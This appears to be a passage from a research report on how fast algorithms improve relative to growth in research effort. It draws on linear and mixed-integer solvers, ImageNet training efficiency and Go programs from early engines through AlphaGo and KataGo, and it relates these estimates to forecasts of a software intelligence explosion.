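The 50-fold gain covers fewer than a third of the mixed-integer problems, because the old solvers did not finish the rest. For 149 of the 240 benchmark problems in the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, no old solver finished within 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for these 149 problems and finished 123 of them in under ten minutes.

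Koch and colleagues could have counted each unsolved problem as taking a full day, which would make the gain on these problems at least 830-fold. They chose not to because the result would then depend on the time limit. If every unsolved problem in the 2017 set counts as taking the whole time limit, the average speed-up is 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. With 7% author growth, the naive ratio rises from 2.5 to 4.0, although neither the solvers nor the problems have changed.

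Running the old solvers for longer rarely helped. Only 14 problems took them between two and 24 hours, so most were either fairly quick or out of reach. A faster computer would not have changed this much, because the old solvers lacked ways to avoid branches. On one problem, the old solver worked through 28,354 branches in 32 hours on the Pentium III, while the new one needed a single branch and under three seconds on the modern computer. It is therefore hardly meaningful to estimate how much computing the old solvers would need to match the new results, just as no practical amount of computing could bring the chess programs of 1995 to the strength of 2015.

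This makes the 50-fold figure an underestimate of what mixed-integer solvers gained. But the comparison also leaves out at least five problems from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB that the new solvers still could not solve, which has the opposite effect. The issue hardly arises for linear programs, because the old solvers eventually solved every one in the test set, given enough time and memory.

### Bixby's earlier record

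Progress in linear programming looks much faster in an earlier record. Robert Bixby, who founded the company behind CPLEX in 1988 and later worked for its rival Gurobi, tracked CPLEX's speed from 1988 to 2004. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that better algorithms made it 3,300 times faster over that period, while computers became 1,600 times faster. The software's speed therefore grew by 51% a year, against 11% in the later comparison. If the number of authors also grew by 7% a year in that period, which nobody has checked, the naive ratio would be 7.

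Some of the difference comes from how Bixby measured. The 1988 version of CPLEX had only one form of the simplex method. For 2004, Bixby took the fastest of three methods on each problem, so his figure includes the full gain from adding the other two. Koch and colleagues compared solvers that had several methods at both the start and the end of the period. Large problems also gained much more than small ones. In *Linear Programming A Historical View* (2022), Bixby describes a production planning model with 1.6 million variables that the 1988 version solved in 29.8 days and the 2003 version solved in 59 seconds on the same computer, a 43,500-fold speedup.

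But Bixby's own 2022 talk also shows a slowdown, with no significant algorithmic gains between 2004 and about 2015, followed by a threefold gain on large models in seven years. Someone who sells solvers has little reason to invent an 11-year standstill, so this is fairly strong evidence that progress slowed. Koch and colleagues likewise describe little theoretical progress in linear programming, and say that each new idea helps a shrinking share of problems. Their ninefold gain must then come largely from the years at either end, the use of several cores, and competition among more companies. They note that a given method in a given solver often did not get faster, but that the fastest combination of method and solver in 2020 beat the fastest in 2001.

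A smooth Jones law does not easily explain a standstill followed by renewed progress when no one has documented a matching change in the number of authors. The history of mixed-integer solvers offers one possible reason for the uneven progress. Bixby found a 29,000-fold gain in CPLEX's mixed-integer code between its first version in 1991 and 2007. More than a tenfold gain came from a single release in 1998, in which the developers built in some thirty years of published theory that commercial solvers had mostly ignored. Dividing that gain by the growth in authors during the 1990s credits it to the wrong researchers. In any field with a large stock of unused ideas, returns could look high in the same way until the stock ran out.

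*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) compares AI progress with 21 years of steady linear programming gains, faster than Moore's law, from successive releases of CPLEX and Gurobi. These gains are probably for mixed-integer programs, because the period and solvers match Bixby's mixed-integer record from 1991 to 2012. Ordinary linear programming stagnated for much of the second half of that period. The paper warns that Gurobi's chief executive designed the benchmark and had an incentive to show large gains.

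### Solvers on graphics processors

In 2020 no leading solver used graphics processors (GPUs). GPUs do many simple calculations at once, but the simplex and interior-point methods depend on factorising huge matrices that are mostly zeros, and that work is hard to split up.

PDLP, a newer method, avoids factorisation. It keeps a trial plan and a trial price for each limit (how much one more hour or sheet of wood would be worth), and repeatedly adjusts the plan towards higher profit and raises the prices of limits that the plan breaks. Each step requires little more than multiplying a matrix by a vector, which suits a GPU, but the method needs many steps. Researchers had long thought such first-order methods too inaccurate for general use. *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Gurobi, COPT, Xpress, the open-source solver HiGHS and NVIDIA's cuOpt all offered GPU versions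 of PDLP.

*Latest Progress in Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2025) reports an October 2025 comparison of solvers on 65 linear programs. The solvers had to find a nearly exact solution, without crossover to a corner of the feasible region.

| Solver | Hardware | Average time (seconds) | Solved, of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPT | Intel desktop processor | 25.3 | 65 |
| PDLP | Intel desktop processor | 421 | 50 |
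| cuPDLP | NVIDIA H100 GPU | 47.1 | 56 |
| cuPDLPx | NVIDIA H100 GPU | 41.1 | 61 |
| cuOpt | NVIDIA H100 GPU | 22.4 | 62 |
| COPT, GPU version | NVIDIA H100 GPU | 21.2 | 64 |

A rerun experiment cannot divide this progress into software and hardware. On the desktop processor, PDLP took 17 times as long as COPT, so by that test the new method is worse. On the H100, much the same method ran about nine times as fast, but the old solvers cannot use that chip. The gain requires both the new method and the new chip. An analyst who credits it to software will get a higher r than one who credits it to hardware, and the data do not support one choice over the other.

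Speed gains between two programs on the same GPU are easier to classify, and only these would count if the stock of chips stayed fixed. *cuPDLPx* (2025) reports speed-ups of two to six times over cuPDLP, the earlier GPU solver. In Mittelmann's test, cuPDLPx's average time was only 13% lower, though it also solved five more problems. The time limit was 1,000 seconds on the GPU and 15,000 on the desktop processor, which probably makes the GPU solvers' averages look too low and understates the difference between them.

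GPUs have so far brought little speedup on problems of ordinary size. The best GPU solver was only 16% faster on average than COPT on a desktop processor. *D-PDLP* (2026) spreads PDLP over several GPUs. With four GPUs, it took 1.86 times as long as COPT's simplex and barrier methods on Mittelmann's public problems at a loose tolerance, and solved 46 problems to COPT's 50. Uses that need an exact corner solution, such as branch and bound, also require crossover, which lengthened COPT's average time on the desktop processor by 52%.

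In the March 2026 update of Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019), four GPU solvers ran 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast on NVIDIA's newer B200 as in the October table. Some of that gain may come from software, since the update lists recent versions, and three of the four solved fewer problems than before. The update also covers 12 giant problems, most of them with tens or hundreds of millions of variables. Together the GPU solvers finished 11 of these, often within ten minutes, but no single solver finished more than eight. As with the mixed-integer problems of 2017, there are no old running times for these problems, so a speedup can't be calculated.

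Mixed-integer solvers have gained less from GPUs. On 233 MIPLIB problems, cuOpt on an H100 found feasible solutions for 225 but proved optimality for only 57. HiGHS, without a GPU, found feasible solutions for 212 and proved optimality for 97. GAMS's *Expanding the focus introducing the mipfeas benchmark* (2026) reports a later round of that test, which moved to a single machine with both a strong CPU and a GPU as a compromise between CPU and GPU solvers.

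The comparison of 2001 and 2020 can no longer be repeated from public results. At a 2018 conference, Gurobi advertised that it was 2.69 times as fast as CPLEX on 99 selected problems out of the 240 in MIPLIB's new benchmark set. It apologised, but the owners of CPLEX and Xpress had their results removed from Mittelmann's benchmarks. Gurobi withdrew in August 2024, according to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*. Of the five new-generation solvers that Koch and colleagues tested, only MOSEK and COPT remain in the public results.

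## Computer vision: computation needed for a fixed accuracy

Researchers measure progress in image recognition by comparing how much computation old and new programs need in training to reach the same accuracy. They cannot just time the programs, as they do with linear programming solvers that reach the same best plan, because an image recognition program can nearly always become a little more accurate. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark, one study found that the computation needed halved every 16 months, and another found that it halved every nine months. If the number of authors grew by 64% a year, as Erdil and colleagues estimate, the naive ratio of efficiency growth to author growth is about 0.8 at 16 months and 1.45 at nine months. Whether r is above one in computer vision therefore depends on how the analyst measures efficiency.

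### ImageNet and AlexNet

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labeled by what they show. The usual benchmark has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program learns from these and then labels images it has not seen. Its top-1 accuracy is the share of new images for which its best guess is right. Its top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among its five best guesses.

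In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, a neural network that reached a top-1 accuracy of about 63% and set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Both studies use it as their baseline.

Computation here is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. This is roughly the number of operations per image, times the number of images, times the number of passes through the training set. A faster chip does not change this count, so the count separates software gains from hardware gains, as a rerun experiment does.

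### Retraining later networks to AlexNet's accuracy

For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI compared AlexNet with 15 later networks. They trained open-source versions with nearly the same settings and counted the operations each network needed to match AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. For EfficientNet, the newest, they used figures from its developers. Five of the later networks each set a new record for the least computation:

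| Network | Year | Passes through the images | Operations per image (billions) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11-fold |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25-fold |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44-fold |

A 44-fold gain in seven years means that training efficiency doubled every 16 months. Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient over the same period. EfficientNet saved computation mostly by needing far fewer passes through the training images, while the ShuffleNets saved more computation per image. Newer networks did not always need less computation. VGG-11, from 2014, is more accurate than AlexNet when fully trained, but it took 1.4 times as much computation to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

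The 44-fold gain is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 training passes. If training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold and the doubling time about 18 months. Hernandez and Brown also changed the later networks' training so that the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) fell smoothly rather than in sudden steps, which often made a network look two to four times as efficient.

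Other choices make the gain look too small. Developers tuned the later networks for final accuracy rather than for reaching AlexNet's accuracy with little computation. The count also starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out any computation AlexNet saved over earlier methods. For this reason, Hernandez and Brown think that 44-fold may greatly understate progress in image classification. On the other hand, they count only the final training run, which leaves out the computation for the automated search that partly produced EfficientNet's design.

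They also measured the computation needed to match a more accurate network, ResNet-50, from 2015. Four years later, EfficientNet reached the same accuracy with a tenth of the computation. They report that efficiency doubled every 17 months, although a tenfold gain in four years implies a doubling time of about 14. Both figures are close to the one for AlexNet's accuracy.

The same paper has a little evidence on running efficiency, the kind that matters most for a software intelligence explosion. Five years after AlexNet, ShuffleNet matched its accuracy with an eighteenth of the operations per image, which means efficiency doubled every 15 months. Three and a half years after ResNet-50, EfficientNet matched its accuracy with a tenth of the operations, a doubling every 13 months. Each rate comes from a single pair of networks.

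The dollar cost of training has followed a very different trend. In DAWNBench, a competition for cheap and fast training, the cost of reaching ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. Better use of chips and cheaper cloud computing contributed to this 184-fold drop, so most of it may not come from needing fewer operations.

### A curve fitted to 124 networks

Erdil and Besiroglu did not retrain anything. They collected 124 networks with published ImageNet results and estimated the training computation of each, mostly from its design, the number of images and the number of passes. They took at most three networks from any paper. They left out new versions of old networks, because these can benefit from later software, and networks that came from an automated design search. They then fitted one equation to all the rest. Without its noise term, it is

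accuracy = S(C) × S(D), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(computation)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

S is an S-shaped curve that levels off at one. C is effective computation and D is effective data, and both rise with the date because algorithms improve. Computation and the number of images are measured as multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The equation then gives an accuracy of 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to AlexNet's actual 63%. A network from 2022 with the same computation and number of images would reach 81%.

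Doubling the computation adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, to C. A year of better algorithms adds 0.159, about as much as one and a half doublings of computation, which is equivalent to one doubling every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the equation to 100 resampled versions of the data and found an average doubling time of nine months, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 25 months.

The interval is wide because the equation has many unknowns and was fitted to only 124 networks. Very different sets of coefficients fit the data almost equally well, and in about 5% of the resampled datasets an ordinary fit gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. The researchers therefore added priors that pull the coefficients towards zero. They could not detect any gain in how well algorithms use data, because the estimated coefficient is 0.019 and its interval includes zero.

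Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much of the improvement from one network to another came from algorithms. They switched the date, the computation and the number of images from the old network's values to the new one's, one at a time and in every possible order, and averaged the effect of each. Algorithms account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and computation for the other 35%. From AlexNet to the much larger ViT-H/14, algorithms and computation each account for about 44%, and additional images for the remaining 12%. Algorithms therefore explain a smaller share of the later progress, but this doesn't mean that research slowed down, because the equation assumes a constant pace. They warn that their data are too poor to test that assumption.

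### Why the two estimates differ

Erdil and Besiroglu mainly blame the choice of accuracy threshold. New algorithms seem to add little if the threshold is low, and an old network may be unable to reach it if it is high. The same problem arises in choosing a level of playing strength in chess.

Some algorithms also help only at a large scale. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy updated a neural network from 1989 with modern techniques and cut its error rate by more than half, without using more computation or data. But a miniature version of the Vision Transformer, the design behind ViT-H/14, did badly when he tried it with the old network's computation. A comparison at AlexNet's accuracy misses the gains from algorithms that need a larger scale.

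The choice of threshold cannot be the whole explanation, though. Under the 2022 paper's fitted equation, the computation needed for 60% top-1 accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's level, halves every 7.7 months, still about twice as fast as in the retraining experiment. The halving time is 6.7 months at 80%, 5.4 months at 84% and about three weeks at 88%. It shortens because, in the equation, a 2012 algorithm trained on AlexNet's 1.28 million images levels off at 86% however much computation it gets, so the saving from newer algorithms becomes very large close to that ceiling.

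Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that the retraining experiment missed improvements in the libraries that run neural networks on graphics chips. This seems a weak explanation because both studies mostly count operations, and a better library runs the same operations faster without reducing their number.

The form of the equation probably matters more. It assumes that a year of research multiplies effective computation by the same factor at every scale. ViT-H/14 used about 8,500 times as much computation as AlexNet. If researchers found an improvement that helps only at that size, the equation would credit small networks with part of the gain. The predicted 81% for a 2022 network of AlexNet's size is at risk of this error, because few people were training such small networks by then. The 16-month figure comes from networks that reached the target, but it covers only one level of accuracy and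 a few record-setting networks.

The two results do not contradict each other statistically, since 16 months lies well inside the interval of 3.6 to 25 months.

### What the choice does to r

The next table divides each measured growth rate of efficiency by the same author growth of 64% a year.

| Measure of efficiency | Doubling time | Naive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Training to AlexNet's accuracy, by retraining | 16 months | 0.8 |
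| Running at AlexNet's accuracy | 15 months | 0.9 |
| Running at ResNet-50's accuracy | 13 months | 1.0 |
| Training, fitted equation | 9 months | 1.45 |
| Training, slow end of the equation's interval | 25 months | 0.5 |
| Training, fast end of the equation's interval | 3.6 months | 3.7 |

The published 90% interval for vision, 0.82 to 2.42, is calculated as if the nine-month doubling time were exact. Uncertainty in the doubling time alone would give a ratio anywhere from 0.5 to 3.7. At a threshold of 88% accuracy, the ratio would be about 19, so a single threshold near the ceiling gives little information about returns to research.

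The retraining experiment measures efficiency at intermediate dates, which a single average does not show. Training efficiency doubled about every 11 months from 2012 to 2014, every 16 months from 2014 to 2017 and every 22 months from 2017 to 2019. Progress slowed while the number of authors was rising steeply, so vision was probably not in steady growth, in which case the naive ratio overestimates r. If the number of authors grew by 64% a year throughout, a noiseless Jones law that passes through the 4.3-fold gain of 2014 and the 44-fold gain of 2019 has an r of about 0.7 when lambda is 1, and about 0.6 when lambda is 0.4.

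The slowdown is uncertain. If AlexNet had stopped after 62 passes, the first two periods would have had nearly the same doubling time, and only the last would look slow. r would still be about 0.7 for either lambda. The growth rate for authors is an average for 2012 to 2022, while the retraining experiment ends in 2019. Since deep learning was new to vision in 2012, the number of authors probably grew faster in the early years, which would lower these ratios further. A broader count of authors would raise them. With growth of 30% a year, the rate assumed earlier for all vision researchers, even the 16-month figure gives a ratio of 1.7.

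The 16-month figure seems a better guide to a software intelligence explosion than the nine-month figure, though it is probably somewhat too pessimistic, for the same reasons as the lower figure in chess. With the narrow author count, the best guess from ImageNet is therefore close to one, and possibly below it, rather than the 1.45 calculated from the nine-month figure.

### Later use of the two figures

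Both figures are still in use, although they describe research that ended by 2022. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites the 16-month figure alongside the more recent finding that the cost of running a language model at the level of GPT-3.5 on a standard knowledge test fell 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. It cautions that the two are not directly comparable, since the first concerns training a vision network and the second the price of using a language model.

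Epoch AI applied the fitted approach to language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is close to the vision result, but the two estimates share some weaknesses because their methods are similar.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the nine-month vision figure as one of four estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient. As continuous growth rates, they are 92% a year for vision, 99% for training language models, 117% for running them and 9% for the gains in language models that do not depend on scale. The 9% comes from retraining old language-model designs with and without individual innovations. It is far below the other three, so the disagreement about scale on ImageNet is even larger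 for language models.

In Tadepalli's model, the rate of efficiency progress is the unknown that matters most for whether a software intelligence explosion happens. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while learning the growth of research input would remove 11%.

Better software may still greatly reduce the computation that image recognition needs. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, roughly estimates the least computation that ImageNet could require. It assumes that a network needs about 40 parameters for each of the 1,000 categories, because the images vary in roughly 40 independent ways. On that basis, ViT-H/14 could have reached its 89% accuracy with about ten billion times less computation. That is 33 doublings of efficiency, which would take 25 years at one doubling every nine months and 44 years at one every 16 months.

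## Go: progress before and after AlphaGo

Go programs changed their basic method in 2006 and again in 2015, and the second change took them from strong amateur level past the best professionals. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of r for Go, but its record is still useful because the fits for chess and ImageNet include no break this large.

### Hand-written programs

Go players measure strength in ranks. Beginners start at about 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale above that. One amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, a free move for the weaker player at the start of the game.

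Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. Grace (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020) found that programs had passed human beginners by 1987 and took another 30 years to pass the best professionals.

The methods that worked in chess did not carry over to Go. A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). It is also much harder to write rules for judging who is ahead in Go.

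Until 2000, the winning program in a yearly contest, the Ing Cup, played young trainee professionals, with prizes for winning at progressively smaller handicaps. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, used these matches to estimate progress at a little under one stone a year. Progress was uneven: the record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change in another three. At the end of 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, won two of three games with 11 stones, which computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* converts into a strength of about 6 kyu. The same site reports that faster processors did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, while chess programs used them to search deeper.

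### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 programmers introduced UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end, and records how often each move led to a win. It starts each new game with the moves that have done best so far, but gives a bonus to moves it has rarely tried. It needs no rules for scoring unfinished positions because it uses only the final result of each game. More processors allow more games, which improve the estimates, so programmers could again benefit from better hardware.

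Grace collected tests in which doubling the computing added about 100 Elo points, with smaller gains as programs got stronger. Zen, one of the best programs, gained almost one rank a year on KGS, an online Go server, between 2009 and 2013. In 2012 Zen beat a top professional with a four-stone handicap. That win implies a strength of about 5.5 dan under computer-go.info's conversion, about ten ranks above Handtalk 15 years earlier.

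Grace found that Go programs gained an average of about one stone a year over three decades, and judged the evidence consistent with hardware supplying around half of that gain. The share depends on how many Elo points a stone is worth. If one KGS rank is worth 230 points, as Silver and colleagues say, hardware that doubles every two years would supply only about a fifth of the yearly gain. But in their own tournament, the ten ranks between GnuGo, an older hand-written program, and Zen are worth about 146 points each, which raises the share to about a third. Programs on KGS could also move to bigger machines over time, so hardware may still have supplied half.

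### AlphaGo and the computing it used

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. It kept the tree search and added two neural networks. A policy network, trained on about 30 million positions from strong human players, suggests likely moves, so that the search looks at fewer of them. A value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search does not have to rely only on playing games to the end. At each step the search follows the move with the highest value of

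Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives ratings for the later versions of AlphaGo. The next table combines them with the ratings from the first AlphaGo paper. The two scales give nearly the same rating to the version that beat Fan Hui (3,140 and 3,144). All programs had at most five seconds a move. TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

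| Program | Method | Hardware during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GnuGo 3.8 (5 kyu) | Hand-written search | 1 CPU | 431 |
| Pachi (2 dan) | Monte Carlo tree search | 16 CPUs | 1,298 |
| Zen 5 (6 dan) | Monte Carlo tree search | 8 CPUs | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone, 2015 (6 dan) | Monte Carlo tree search | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, October 2015, one machine | Tree search with networks | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
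| AlphaGo, October 2015, many machines | Tree search with networks | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | Tree search with networks | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | One combined network | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | One combined network, no human games | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was rated 1,211 Elo points above Crazy Stone. That gap is about five ranks at 230 points per rank, or eight at 146. At the usual pace of about one rank a year, Go programs seemed to have made five to eight years of progress at once.

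Much of that lead came from hardware. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo with different numbers of GPUs at two seconds a move. It scored 2,181 with one GPU, 2,890 with eight and 3,168 with 280. With one GPU, its lead over Crazy Stone was only about 250 points, or one to two years of progress at the old rate. This figure is probably too low, because AlphaGo had less time per move than Crazy Stone and its 40 search threads shared one GPU.

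*performance trends in ai* (2017) cites the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who argued that AlphaGo was not very surprising given its hardware, data and the effort behind it. That effort was unusually large. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written most earlier programs, while the AlphaGo paper has 20 authors. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in playing strength and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was only about a year too early.

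However, AlphaGo without its networks scored 1,457 on the same 48 CPUs, well below Crazy Stone. The networks added more than 1,400 points, but they ran on GPUs, which the older programs did not use. As with the GPU solvers for linear programming, the gain cannot be cleanly divided between the method and the chips.

The gains after March 2016 are easier to credit to software, because Master was 1,119 points stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol and played on 4 TPUs instead of 48. Silver and colleagues traced about 600 points to residual connections and about another 600 to merging the two networks into one. Residual connections came from image recognition, so a count of Go researchers would miss the work behind them. Training, however, had come to use far more computation. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) cites an OpenAI estimate that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as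 much computation as AlexNet had six years before.

### Training computation for a given strength

Once programs had passed every human player, researchers began to ask how much computation it takes to train a program to a given strength. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown compare AlphaGo Zero with AlphaZero, its more general successor. AlphaZero's whole training run used 4.4 times less computation, and it matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. The saving is therefore

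4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 ≈ 8

An eightfold gain in about a year means that efficiency doubled every four months. Hernandez and Brown warn that this gain is the work of one research group over a short time and should not be interpreted in the same way as the ImageNet trend. The time between the programs is also approximate, and each month of error in it changes the doubling time by ten days.

KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, saved more compute. Like AlphaZero, it learns by playing itself. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after 19 days on about 27 GPUs. That is 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth of the roughly 74 that ELF used on the same type of chip. Wu estimates that KataGo used at most a tenth of the compute of Leela Zero, a volunteer project that trained over several years.

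Wu also removed KataGo's improvements one at a time, in runs of about two days, and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

| Improvement | Saving in training time |
|---|---|
| Searching deeply on only some moves, so that more games fit into the same computation | 1.37-fold |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then removing them from the training data | 1.25-fold |
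| Letting the network see the whole board at once | 1.60-fold |
| Predicting the opponent's reply as well | 1.30-fold |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | 1.65-fold |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55-fold |

Together these improvements give a gain of about 9.1-fold, well short of 50-fold. Wu thinks this figure understates the true gain, since several techniques helped more as training went on, and attributes part of the remaining gap to infrastructure and implementation. ELF may also have been easy to beat on efficiency, because its developers set out to reproduce AlphaZero. The last two improvements, which give about 2.6-fold, rely on knowledge of Go, although Wu expects predicting parts of a result to help elsewhere. The first four, which give about 3.6-fold, are a better guide to what other fields could reuse.

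All these comparisons start from programs that were already superhuman, so they leave out the largest step. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, DeepMind's earlier game-playing method, to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation or more. At 100 Elo points per doubling, the tree-search program Crazy Stone would have needed about 4,000 times as much computation to match the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, and more in practice, because each further doubling adds fewer points.

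KataGo has kept improving, but with much more computation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's later networks had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the 19-day run. The strength of those networks is therefore a poor measure of how much the training method itself has improved.

### Adversaries and ratings

The same 2022 paper describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. It won even when KataGo searched very deeply, and a human player learned the strategy and won with it too. The attack lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it, a threat that human players handle easily.

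KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the training data, but this defence has only partly worked. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a retrained adversary won 65% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network. Another won 56% against the May 2024 network, at 65,536 positions searched per move.

By the Elo formula, a 65% score puts the adversary about 108 points above KataGo. This gap is not a sensible measure of general strength, because the adversary had trained against this one opponent. Elo assumes that one number per player predicts every result, which is false here. The ratings in the earlier table come from games among programs that shared many weaknesses, so they measure strength against similar programs.

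Work on defending KataGo takes effort and computation but may not raise its rating against ordinary programs. An estimate of r that counts this work as research input and uses the rating as output will be lower, even though the program has improved in a way its users care about.

### An illustrative range for r

There is no published count of Go researchers over time, so rough figures can only illustrate the range of r consistent with the data.

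The estimates for the years before AlphaGo assume that programs gained one stone a year and that each doubling of computing added 100 Elo points. If a stone is worth 146 points and software supplied half the gain, software efficiency doubled 0.73 times a year, a continuous growth rate of 51%. If a stone is worth 230 points and hardware supplied only 50 of them, software efficiency doubled 1.8 times a year, a continuous rate of 125%. For research input, the table uses the continuous growth rates of the number of authors in three other fields.

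| Assumed growth in research input | Naive ratio, software growing 51% a year | Naive ratio, software growing 125% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7% a year, as in linear programming | 7.3 | 18 |
| 46% a year, as in reinforcement learning | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 64% a year, as in deep-learning vision | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The range of 0.8 to 18 is too wide to be a useful estimate. Values above one look more likely, because a field of individuals and small university groups probably did not grow by 64% a year for long. But these ratios are based on the assumption of steady growth, and Go programming changed methods in 2006, in the middle of the period.

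The training figures after AlphaGo are even less useful. An eightfold saving in a year gives a naive ratio below one only if research input grew more than eightfold that year, which is implausible for a single group.

### Fitting a series across the change of method

Go ratings up to 2014 form a fairly smooth series, and fitting the Jones law to them would have projected a gain of about one stone a year. Yamashita's extrapolation shows that this was a reasonable way to forecast when programs would reach the top professionals, but it would have underestimated the progress that followed. In about two years, ratings rose 3,256 points from the Crazy Stone of 2015 to AlphaGo Zero, or 14 ranks at 230 points each.

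An estimate of r fitted through 2015 depends on how it treats AlphaGo's jump. Suppose software efficiency doubled once a year from 2006 to 2015, or nine times. AlphaGo on one machine was rated 961 points above Crazy Stone. If the whole gap is due to software, it adds 9.6 doublings at 100 points per doubling, and r comes out 2.1 times as high for the same growth in research input. Using AlphaGo's single-GPU rating instead adds 2.5 doublings and raises r by only 30%. Counting AlphaGo's large team as new research input would reduce both increases.

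The analyst could also treat the jump as luck, as Erdil and colleagues did when they allowed for sudden upward shocks in chess. Doing so would hardly change r. But AlphaGo's lead on one machine was nine times Stockfish's gain from its neural network in 2020, and a noise term wide enough to cover a jump that large would make almost any value of lambda and beta compatible with the rest of the record.

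Fitting each method separately seems best, because returns probably diminished at different rates for hand-written programs, tree search and neural networks. Each period would then need its own four data points, each with a figure for research input. The public comparisons of training computation since AlphaGo are AlphaZero with AlphaGo Zero, and KataGo with ELF and Leela Zero. None of them includes a figure for research input.

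## How the choice of domains biases the estimates

Published estimates of r come from fields where people noticed progress, a benchmark measured it and the records survived, so these fields are not a random sample of software research. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, looked at 113 kinds of algorithm from textbooks and found that nearly half had barely improved. Adding fields like these lowers the average r, possibly below one. But a forecast for language models needs the r of one fast-moving field, so it is less clear how much the average matters.

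### Fast progress attracts attention

Grace's 2013 survey covers SAT solving, game-playing programs, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (solvers for planning and scheduling problems) and machine learning. In these areas, better algorithms contributed roughly 50–100% as much to progress as better hardware did. Grace recommends treating such estimates as optimistic rather than representative, because the algorithms people write about may be the ones that improved fastest.

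Grace mostly collected figures on output, so the survey does not determine r. If hardware efficiency doubles every two years, software efficiency grew by 17–35% a year. The naive ratio would then be 2.5–5 if the number of authors grew by 7% a year, as in linear programming, or 0.4–0.8 if it grew by 46%, as in reinforcement learning.

The survey includes some examples because they showed large gains. It took the physics simulations from people who had chosen them in hindsight to show how much software had improved. Mixed-integer programming drew attention because some of its algorithms roughly doubled in speed each year.

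SAT solving shows how much the choice of problems can bias the estimates. Between 2007 and 2011, the time needed to solve problems that were reused from one competition to the next fell by an average of 19% a year. The SAT researcher João Marques-Silva separately collected problems that illustrate the field's fast progress. On one of them, the time fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001, although part of that 180,000-fold gain probably came from faster computers.

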